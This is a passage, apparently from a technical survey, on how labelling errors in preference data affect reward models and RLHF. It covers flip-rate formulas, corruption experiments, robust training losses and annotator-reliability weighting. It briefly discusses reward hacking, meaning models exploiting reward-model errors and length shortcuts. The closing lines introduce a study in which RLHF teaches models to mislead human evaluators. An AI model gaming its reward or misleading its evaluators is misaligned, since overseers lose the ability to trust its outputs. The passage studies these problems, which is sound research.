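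$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

When 17% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that 88% of annotators prefer gets only 75% of the labels. In general, if a share $p$ of annotators prefer an answer and a share $e$ of labels are flipped, the answer gets a share $\tilde p$ of the labels, where $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. The majority's margin over one half shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, which is the annotators' skill. The better answer still gets most of the labels as long as $e$ is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the worse answer gets most of them.

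A standard reward model treats these smaller majorities as smaller reward gaps. The table shows the effect of 17% flips.

| True reward gap | Annotators who prefer the better answer | Labels that favour it | Apparent reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 1.50 |

No gap can look larger than 1.59, because 17% of the labels favour the worse answer even when every annotator prefers the better one.

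Random labelling errors shrink large gaps more than small ones, which can put answers in the wrong order if annotators never compare them directly. Suppose X is 4 points better than Z, while Y is 1.5 points better than W, which is 1.5 points better than Z. X is then the best answer, since Y is only 3 points above Z. Annotators compare X with Z, Y with W, and W with Z. The errors shrink the gap between X and Z to 1.50 points and each of the 1.5-point gaps to about 0.89, so Y appears to be 1.79 points above Z and ranks ahead of X. More labels on the same pairs would not correct the order, but direct comparisons of X and Y would help.

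Some minority choices reflect disagreement rather than flips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers' rewards differ by 1 point, 27% of annotators choose the lower-reward answer even if nobody makes a mistake. Some of the labellers' estimated 17% error may be disagreement of this kind, in which case $e$ is smaller.

### The cost in extra labels

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the first of two answers. Without flipped labels, it takes about 380 labels before the 95% interval around that share excludes an even split. If 17% of labels are randomly flipped, the share falls to 53.3% and the number of labels needed rises to about 880. The flips shrink the majority's lead over 50% to 0.66 times its original size, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that lead. Near a tie, a flip rate of $e$ therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

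| Annotator accuracy | Labels needed, relative to perfect annotators |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times |
| 83% | 2.3 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 60% | 25 times |
| 55% | 100 times |

Measuring a large reward gap requires an even greater increase in labels. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer and 17% of labels are then flipped at random, estimating the gap equally precisely takes about eight times as many labels as it would without the flips. It is still easy to find out which answer is better.

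In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found the same factor, $1/(1-2e)^2$, in an upper bound on the data needed to train a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. Their bound applies to a simplified type of language model.

### New items or repeated labels

A project can use those extra labels on new comparisons or on having several people judge the same ones. The majority vote of three such labellers has a skill of 0.85, as in the previous section. Near a tie, a label's value is proportional to its squared skill, so the majority vote is worth 0.72 of a perfect label. Three labels on different comparisons are worth 0.44 each, or 1.31 in total. New comparisons are therefore better value unless producing one costs more than about two labels.

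*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) also concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer several times, if the annotators' quality is above a threshold. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to a standard set of handwritten digits. They found that repeated labels became more important as noise increased, and their classifiers deteriorated when too many labels were wrong. The calculation above assumes that training averages over errors efficiently, which a neural network doesn't do if it memorises individual wrong labels.

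More labels also don't help if they have faults other than random flips. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Random flips are unlikely to explain the difference, because even with 40% of them flipped, 12 million labels should be worth about 480,000 perfect ones. In the same project, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model to beat an earlier one almost nine times its size. The uncurated pairs probably contained errors that don't average out, or comparisons that added little new information.

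### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels on between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Wu trained two kinds of reward model at each swap rate, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

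Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, it still matched more than 61% of the test labels, and with 50% swapped, its accuracy was no better than chance. The average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16% of the labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts that gaps near a tie halve at 25% and larger gaps halve sooner. The smaller model's result fits this prediction, but the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted.

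Wu warns that a reward model's measured accuracy hides the damage done by labelling errors. One reason is that the test labels contain errors too, which shrink differences in accuracy just as they shrink majorities. If a quarter of the test labels are flipped at random, a 10-point drop in true accuracy appears as a 5-point drop.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and replaced some of the grades with random ones. A random grade favours the right response about half the time, so replacing half of the grades is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

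| Labels replaced at random | Approximate share of flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

As the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell by 14 points on safety and 13 on hard chat questions. The paper suggests that noise affects safety preferences less, but the main difference is that safety accuracy started higher.

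In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the quality of the trained language model. They treated a large reward model's judgements as the truth, flipped some of them, and used DPO to train a smaller model on summarisation and dialogue. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. With less than 30% noise, ten more points of noise reduced this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the table of labels needed, where going from 40% to 45% errors quadruples the number. Even at 45% noise, training still improved the model overall.

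*PORT* (2026) also finds that DPO gets worse as noise rises. DPO's score on a measure based on the PKU-Beaver models fell from 0.45 with 20% noise to 0.38 with 40%.

### Selecting for high scores also selects for errors

Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Among 64 answers, the best would be about 2.3 points above average in quality. The highest-scoring answer would be only about 1.7 points above average in quality, and its score would overstate its quality by about 1.7 points, because choosing the highest score favours large positive errors as well as high quality.

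In this example, quality still rises as n grows, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one answer in 200 is bad but gets an enormous score, perhaps because it invents impressive details. The chance that the candidates include such an answer, which then wins, is 2% with four candidates, 27% with 64 and 99% with 1,024. This decline under heavy selection is called over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not they are good.

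Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, showed how label noise can produce this pattern. To simulate human feedback cheaply, they made 13 annotators by prompting three OpenAI models in different ways. They then replaced half of the labels with coin flips, which reversed about 25% of all labels. A simpler version used one GPT-4 prompt and no coin flips.

With real human labels, trained models improved up to a point and then got worse as optimisation continued, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. To find out why, the researchers tested the flips and the variety of annotators separately, using best-of-n selection. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, whether the labels came from one annotator or 13. Adding flips caused most of the over-optimisation. In a further test with flip rates of 0%, 17.5%,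 25% and 35%, 25% was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation.

This is good evidence that random errors alone can cause over-optimisation, even though the better answer still gets most of the labels. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy labels makes larger scoring errors, and selection favours the answers it scores too highly. But the researchers chose the 25% flip rate because it produced the effect, so it is not an estimate of how often people err. With the flips, one simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 26% for the simulation without flips. The experiment also used only 10,000 instructions and a model with 7 billion parameters. More labels should reduce the scoring errors and delay the decline.

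The choice of simulated annotator also affected how much people liked the trained model's outputs. Human judges preferred the model trained on the noisy simulation to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before this training. Training on the single GPT-4 prompt raised the figure to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%. Comparing the two simulations doesn't isolate the effect of flipped labels, because they also used different annotators.

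Wu tested best-of-n selection with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, using the noisy reward models to choose answers and the model trained on unswapped labels to score the chosen ones. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Because the scoring model was trained on the same dataset, the test measures how closely the noisy models agree with it, not what people would think of the answers. Wu also notes that the scores each noisy model gave its own chosen answers rose with n, even at 50% swaps. This rise isn't evidence that the answers improved, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of four even if all of them are random.

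Noise may also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were swapped. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so a likely explanation is that length is easy to learn and remains detectable when noise obscures subtler signs of quality. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly attribute over-optimisation to noisy labels combined with such shortcuts. Their reward model adds up a small number of non-negative features, which is meant to suppress the shortcuts, and they report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation.

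### When the error rate depends on the item

Real annotators are more likely to err on some items than others, but some of these differences are harmless. For example, an annotator who favours whichever answer appears first might err on 10% of items where the better answer is first and 24% where it is second. If the order is random, this is equivalent to flipping each label with 17% probability. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result for preference pairs.

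Errors that depend on the content of the answers don't cancel in this way, but the better answer in each pair still gets most of the labels as long as the error rate is below one half on every item. Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of noise that mostly affected close pairs, and both did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate. But if the error rate exceeds one half on some kinds of item, more labels make the model more confident in the wrong answer on those items. The two situations can have the same average error rate.

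Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, studied the harmful kind of error. They calculated each label's flip probability from features such as answer length and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, so whether a label flipped depended entirely on its item. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is usually clear. The table compares DPO with their method, FA-DPO, which tries to learn which labels flipped. Accuracy is measured on clean test pairs, and the win rate is against the model before this training, as judged by another language model.

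| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO accuracy | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| 10% | 94% | 34% | 99% | 89% |
| 20% | 84% | 30% | 98% | 83% |
| 30% | 73% | 21% | 99% | 88% |
| 40% | 59% | 27% | 99% | 79% |

A model that learned the corrupted labels perfectly, including the rule behind the flips, would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on clean pairs. DPO's accuracy was close to these figures. Wu's random swaps followed no rule that a model could learn, and accuracy hardly changed at first. Accuracy doesn't always reflect output quality, though. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, 40% flips reduced DPO's accuracy from 68% to 52% but lowered its win rate only from 67% to 64%.

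Wu also reversed the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the smallest-gap pairs made the smaller reward model disagree with the version trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the largest-gap pairs and 20% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially damaging. But an annotator who finds a pair ambiguous is likely to guess, and so to be wrong about half the time. The experiment reversed every label in the group, so it shows the effect of consistent mistakes on close pairs rather than the effect of guessing.

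### Training methods that allow for errors

Several methods change the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. The ordinary loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded choice. If the flip rate $e$ is known, Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{recorded choice}) - e\,\ell(\text{opposite choice})}{1-2e}$$

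If 17% of labels are flipped, the loss for the recorded choice gets a weight of 1.26 and the loss for the opposite choice a weight of −0.26. Averaged over the possible flips, the weighted loss equals the loss on the correct labels. The weighting removes the systematic shrinkage of reward gaps, but it can't restore lost information, so the model still needs the extra labels.

The researchers tested the method, robust DPO, by training a model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The reviews scored an average of 0.99 out of 1, the same as after training on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Label smoothing, an older remedy that trains the model to be less sure of every label, scored 0.83, which is worse than no correction. This is an easy test for robust DPO, because the task is simple and the labels were flipped in exactly the way the loss assumes. When Xu and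 colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in HH_Golden by their rule, robust DPO's accuracy was 57%, slightly below ordinary DPO's.

FA-DPO instead estimates a separate flip probability for each item and uses it in the formula for $\tilde p$. It nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy shown in the table above. But Xu and colleagues generated the flips from similar features, with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, and real mistakes may not follow such a formula. When no flips were added, so that any errors were the annotators' own, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next best method on UltraFeedback but had no advantage in win rate.

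Uniform corrections also need a value for $e$, and published estimates can be misleading. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the error-detection program Cleanlab to estimate noise in public preference datasets. Their estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, no model could match more than 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matches about 74%. The high estimates are probably due to Pan and colleagues judging answers one at a time, which would explain why they count exactly twice as many examples in HH-RLHF as it has training pairs. A good answer that lost to a better one could then look like a labelling error.

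Their own method, SelectiveRM, leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst with the labels of similar answers. They report that it outperforms earlier methods. It depends on similar answers deserving similar ratings and on leaving out roughly the right share, since dropping too many labels may remove unusual but correct ones.

Using an ordinary classifier as the reward model may also help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models on simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classifiers lost less accuracy as errors increased.

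Some projects try to correct the labels before training. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels where a reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Models trained with DPO on the changed labels improved more than models trained on the originals. This suggests that the reversals fixed more mistakes than they introduced, though some of the reversed labels may have recorded minority tastes.

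## Weighting preference annotators by estimated reliability

Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. A project that records who gave each label can instead estimate each annotator's accuracy and rely more on the accurate ones. But the methods from earlier sections compare several people's labels for the same item, and many preference datasets have only one label for each pair of answers.

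Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, found a way around this when ranking documents by reading difficulty. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each item a score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and each annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$. If $p_{ij}$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, annotator $k$ prefers $i$ with probability

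$$\eta_k\,p_{ij} + (1-\eta_k)(1-p_{ij})$$

This is the previous section's formula for flipped labels, with a separate flip rate of $1-\eta_k$ for each annotator. Labels from an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 therefore have no effect on the scores, and if the reliability is below 0.5, a vote for one item counts as evidence for the other. The algorithm alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities.

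A label can affect an annotator's estimated reliability even if nobody else judged the same pair, because an item's score depends on every comparison it appears in. For example, if other people's labels put X far above Y and Y far above Z, an annotator who prefers Z to X gets a lower reliability estimate.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators with an average accuracy of 67% who gave 4,000 labels on 100 items. The table shows how many pairs of items each method ranked in the right order.

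| How the labels were spread | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 85% | 96% |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80% | 89% |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 75% | 79% |

With one label per pair, the estimated reliabilities also had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. However, each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, while an answer in RLHF data often appears in only one. Crowd-BT could then fit every label perfectly by adjusting the scores, and would learn nothing about the annotators. A reward model can partly make up for the missing comparisons because it predicts scores from the text, so what it learns from one prompt can carry over to others. But it also learns any mistakes that most annotators make.

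Crowd-BT also has a mirror solution. When the simulated annotators were only 33% accurate on average, it put 11% of pairs in the right order if initialized with perfect accuracy for every annotator, and 90% if initialized with each annotator's score on five gold pairs.

The gains on real data are smaller. In Chen and colleagues' test, 624 people compared passages from 491 documents, and Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) retested both models on a version of this dataset and on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looks older. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0% on the passages and from 79.01% to 79.17% on the faces. When the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of workers, models that estimate each worker's reliability remained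 much more accurate than the ordinary one.

Near a tie, a label's value is proportional to the square of its annotator's skill, so the benefit of ideal weights depends on how much skill varies. If annotators average 83% accuracy with a standard deviation of five percentage points, ideal weights help only as much as collecting about 2% more labels. If 44% of annotators guess and the rest are equally skilled, ideal weights help as much as collecting about 80% more. The face dataset already excluded workers who failed gold questions, so weighting could add little.

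Shejole and colleagues' own model multiplies the score gap by the worker's reliability instead of flipping labels. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 then picks the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88% of the time when it is 4. For a Crowd-BT worker with a reliability of 0.8, the figures are 64% and 79%. Shejole and colleagues' model therefore suits people who judge imprecisely, while Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes answer without looking. The two models' accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point on both datasets.

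### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the Dawid-Skene method to prepare labels for training a language model. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several labels per pair:

1. Convert each annotator's judgement into one of three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.
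2. Run the EM algorithm to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and the probability of each true label.
3. Score each annotator by their average accuracy across the three true labels.
4. Give each pair its most probable label, and discard the pair if that label is a tie.
5. Multiply each remaining pair's training loss by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable annotators.

To calculate the weight, RGPO ignores tie votes and finds the share $P$ of the remaining votes that favour one answer, counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's score. The weight $w$ is then

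$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad w = \tfrac12\,(1+\tanh s)$$

Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first answer and one with a score of 0.5 prefers the second. Then $P$ is 0.8 and the weight is 0.64. If all four had equal scores, the weight would be 0.59. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, which is less than twice the 0.5 that an evenly split pair gets.

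Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on helpfulness labels from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, from 227 annotators, and the HelpSteer2 data has 11,824 pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using DPO and the related methods SimPO and IPO. The baselines weighted the annotators' labels equally and also left out ties. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models. The table shows win rates in percent without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length.

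| Model and method | MultiPref, AlpacaEval | MultiPref, Arena-Hard | HelpSteer2, AlpacaEval | HelpSteer2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| Llama, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
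| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| Qwen, IPO | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 22 of the 24 win rates, usually by one to three points. The largest gains came where SimPO had made the model much worse. Llama won 36.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons before this training, so the 26.1% it reached with RGPO on HelpSteer2 was still a decline.

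HelpSteer2 also doesn't record who gave each rating. Huang and colleagues used a rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, so one "annotator" may be many people. They argue that the positions still carry information because estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across the six positions. Even if so, a gain on this dataset is not evidence that scoring individual people helps.

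Another experiment removed parts of RGPO in turn, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. It also tested a simple filter that dropped labels the annotators had marked as unsure or guessed.

| Version | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Drop unsure labels | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

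Weighting alone had almost no effect. Adding it to the reliability step improved results by about one point, but results varied by more than that when Huang and colleagues changed how steeply the weights rise with agreement. The flattest weights they tried, from 0.5 to 0.66, gave the best AlpacaEval result (39.1%).

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reliability step, which relabels some pairs and discards others. On MultiPref, it raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, leaving 7,424 training pairs instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with more efficient training, but the time per epoch fell by 19%, as did the number of pairs. No experiment discarded the same pairs while keeping the baseline's labels for the rest, so the effects of relabeling and discarding can't be fully separated.

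Discarding probably matters more, because the method will seldom reverse a clear majority. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. If their errors are evenly spread, a vote from someone at 0.8 multiplies the odds of a label by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a vote from someone at 0.5 multiplies them by 0.5/0.25 = 2. Three annotators at 0.5 can therefore exactly cancel one at 0.8, even though these scores are at opposite ends of the range.

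Huang and colleagues conclude from the confidence filter that RGPO does more than remove doubtful data. But the filter removed only 4% of labels, while RGPO removed 19% of the training pairs, so a stricter filter might have closed more of the gap. OpenAI found in 2020 that dropping weak labellers didn't help. That is compatible with these results, since RGPO drops contested pairs and keeps everyone's votes on the others.

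### Judging users by which model they prefer

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted to find out, but may click without reading. The company can't compare the user's choice with other people's, because nobody else judges the same pair, and it can't easily add gold questions or repeats, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest producing one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Careful users should then choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users do.

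Let $\mu$ be the probability that a careful user prefers the stronger model's answer. If a user reads carefully on a share $\eta$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest, they choose the stronger model with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.9 for one option in a comparison, a fully attentive user chooses that option 90% of the time, a half-attentive one 70% and a careless one 50%. Such a comparison works like a gold item whose answer key is right 90% of the time.

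The estimates are useful only if the gap between the models is large. After 50 comparisons, the standard error of a half-attentive user's estimated $\eta$ is about 0.16 if $\mu$ is 0.9, but 0.70 if $\mu$ is 0.6, which makes the estimate useless. Cai and Li reduce the noise by using EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, then combining that estimate with each user's record. They suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. As with the program that predicted tax fraud, an error in $\mu$ hardly affects the ranking of users.

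Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with up to 50 comparisons each. The users' careful choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin flips. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the DPO-trained model's win rate against the model it started from in all eight settings. The gains ranged from one to eight percentage points, such as from 67% to 68% in one setting and from 63% to 67% in another.

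They also varied the two models that wrote the answers:

| $\mu$ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both answers, the filter had no information to use and the gain disappeared, as expected. This shows that the method can find careless users whose behavior fits the formula. The result is weak evidence about real people, because the reward model that made the users' careful choices also judged the trained models.

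The method also can't separate taste from attention without further assumptions. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or attentive on only 20% of comparisons with $\mu = 1$. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, an attentive user who prefers short answers will appear inattentive. Cai and Li's main experiments give all users the same known $\mu$.

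### Checks by experts and by the annotators themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* uses the same model of attention for paid annotators, who can differ in taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare having an expert relabel some of an annotator's items with showing the annotator some items twice. The chances of a match are

$$\text{expert: } \frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \text{repeat: } \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

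Here $c$ measures how strongly the expert and the wider population favour the same answers. If 75% of people prefer the first answer to a question and the expert would choose it with 75% probability, that item contributes $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.25$ to the average. The quantity $\delta$ is how often a careful annotator is so undecided that they pick at random when the question is repeated.

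If every item is like that one, a fully attentive annotator matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is attentive on 80% of items matches 60% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other takes about 4,100 expert labels. If $\delta$ is 0.1, they match their own earlier labels 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats are enough.

Repeats are more informative whenever $1-\delta$ exceeds $c$. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because careful people should remain consistent, but they assumed values of $\delta$ instead of measuring it. Figures from the section on OpenAI's labellers cast some doubt on their expectation. The 68% self-agreement on repeated ChatGPT comparisons implies that $(1-\delta)\eta$ is 0.36, while the labellers' 73% agreement with researchers implies that $c\,\eta$ is 0.46. The tasks were different,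 so the comparison is inconclusive, but repeats may not be more informative in practice.

The repeat formula also assumes that someone who reads an item carefully once will do so again. If attention varies independently each time, an annotator who is attentive 80% of the time gives the same answer on 79% of repeats, not 86%, and the formula estimates that they are attentive only 64% of the time. This error doesn't change how annotators rank, but a fixed pass mark would be too harsh.

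### Minority views that look like carelessness

The main objection to weighting annotators is that it can give little or no weight to careful people who disagree with the majority. Suppose one answer is clearly better in half of the pairs. In the other half, the answers differ only in length, and 80% of annotators prefer the shorter one. Careful annotators report their own preference correctly 90% of the time. The table shows how four annotators would score if the estimator treated the majority's preference as the true label.

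| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | Same choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes short answers | 90% | 82% |
| Careful, likes long answers | 50% | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 50% | 100%, or 0% if the order is reversed |

Crowd-BT would give the careful person who likes long answers no more influence than the coin-flipper. If 80% of the pairs differed only in length, it would estimate that person's accuracy at 26% and count their votes for long answers as votes for short ones.

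RGPO limits the damage differently, by dropping or down-weighting pairs on which people disagree. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. But a model trained this way still learns mainly from questions on which people's tastes agree, and it learns the dominant view from any contested pairs it does use.

There is evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of finding spammers, including MACE and agreement measures, on fairly subjective tasks. With most of them, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without removing spammers any more effectively. Most spammers' labels were distributed similarly to good annotators' labels, and spammers were often less random than other people. The methods worked best when they removed very few annotators.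 *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, criticizes agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha because a project can raise its score simply by removing people who disagree.

Repeating items is one way to estimate reliability without penalizing annotators for disagreeing with the majority, since the careful minority annotator in the table is as consistent as the majority. Reversing the order of the answers when an item is repeated also helps identify annotators who always pick the first answer, but not those who always pick the longer one.

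Another reply is to let groups of annotators have different true labels. Cai and Li suggest giving each group of users its own $\mu$, for example one each for doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology. In a simulation with two groups whose members were known, their algorithm's estimates moved towards the correct values of 0.6 and 0.9. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, which doesn't require knowing their backgrounds.

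*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates a separate answer for each group while also screening for spammers. In simulations with 10% spam, the model needed more labels per item to recover the opinions of smaller minorities. If 10% of annotators belong to a group and three people label each item, 73% of items get no label from that group. With 15 people per item, 21% still get none. A dataset with one label per pair can therefore reveal a minority's taste only through patterns across many pairs.

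Group models can also misclassify a shared bad habit as a taste. If a fifth of annotators pick the longer answer without reading, they agree with each other just as people who like detail do. Golden questions can help if the better answer is clear and is not usually the longer one. In the example above, the careful person who likes long answers would get 90% of such questions right, while someone who only looks at length would get about half.

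## When annotators make the same mistake

A project can identify annotators who always pick the longer answer when other annotators disagree with them. If everyone has the same habit, the labels contain no sign of it.

Suppose three annotators have misread the same rule in their instructions. All three give the wrong answer on the 20% of yes-or-no items that the rule covers. On the other 80%, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each annotator's true accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

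Any two annotators agree on every item the rule covers and on 82% of the others, so they agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 85.6% of all items. The agreement equations then give each annotator a skill of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.856 - 1} = 0.84$ and an accuracy of 92%, which is 20 points too high.

Another three annotators might always be right on the items the rule covers and 90% accurate on the rest. Their true accuracy is 92%, and they agree with one another exactly as often as the first three do, so the votes can't show which group a project has hired. Checking how well the model fits doesn't help either, because three independent annotators with 92% accuracy would produce each combination of votes at the same rate as either group.

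Unanimous labels are much less reliable than they look. The three annotators who misread the rule agree on 78% of items, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. If the annotators made independent errors and were each 92% accurate, only 0.06% of their unanimous labels would be wrong.

Hiring more people who misread the rule doesn't help. Every pair still agrees 85.6% of the time, so any three annotators give an estimated accuracy of 92%. With three annotators, the majority label is right on 78% of items, and adding more such annotators can never raise that above 80%. With 20 annotators, the people running the project might notice that the labels are unanimous on 30% of items, when independent annotators with 92% accuracy would be unanimous on only 20%. They would probably conclude that some items are very easy, but two thirds of the unanimous labels would be wrong.

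Suppose a fourth annotator has read the rule correctly and is 90% accurate on everything. They agree with each of the others on only 68% of items, so the equations give them an estimated accuracy of 71%, while the other three still get 92%. A project that kept its highest scorers would dismiss the only person who understood the instructions. Gold items would reveal the problem if whoever wrote their answers had also read the rule correctly.

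### Evaluators misled by a trained model

People can also make the same mistake because the same wrong answer looks convincing to all of them. RLHF could make this worse, since it trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people evaluate a model's output on tasks with known answers, before and after RLHF (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

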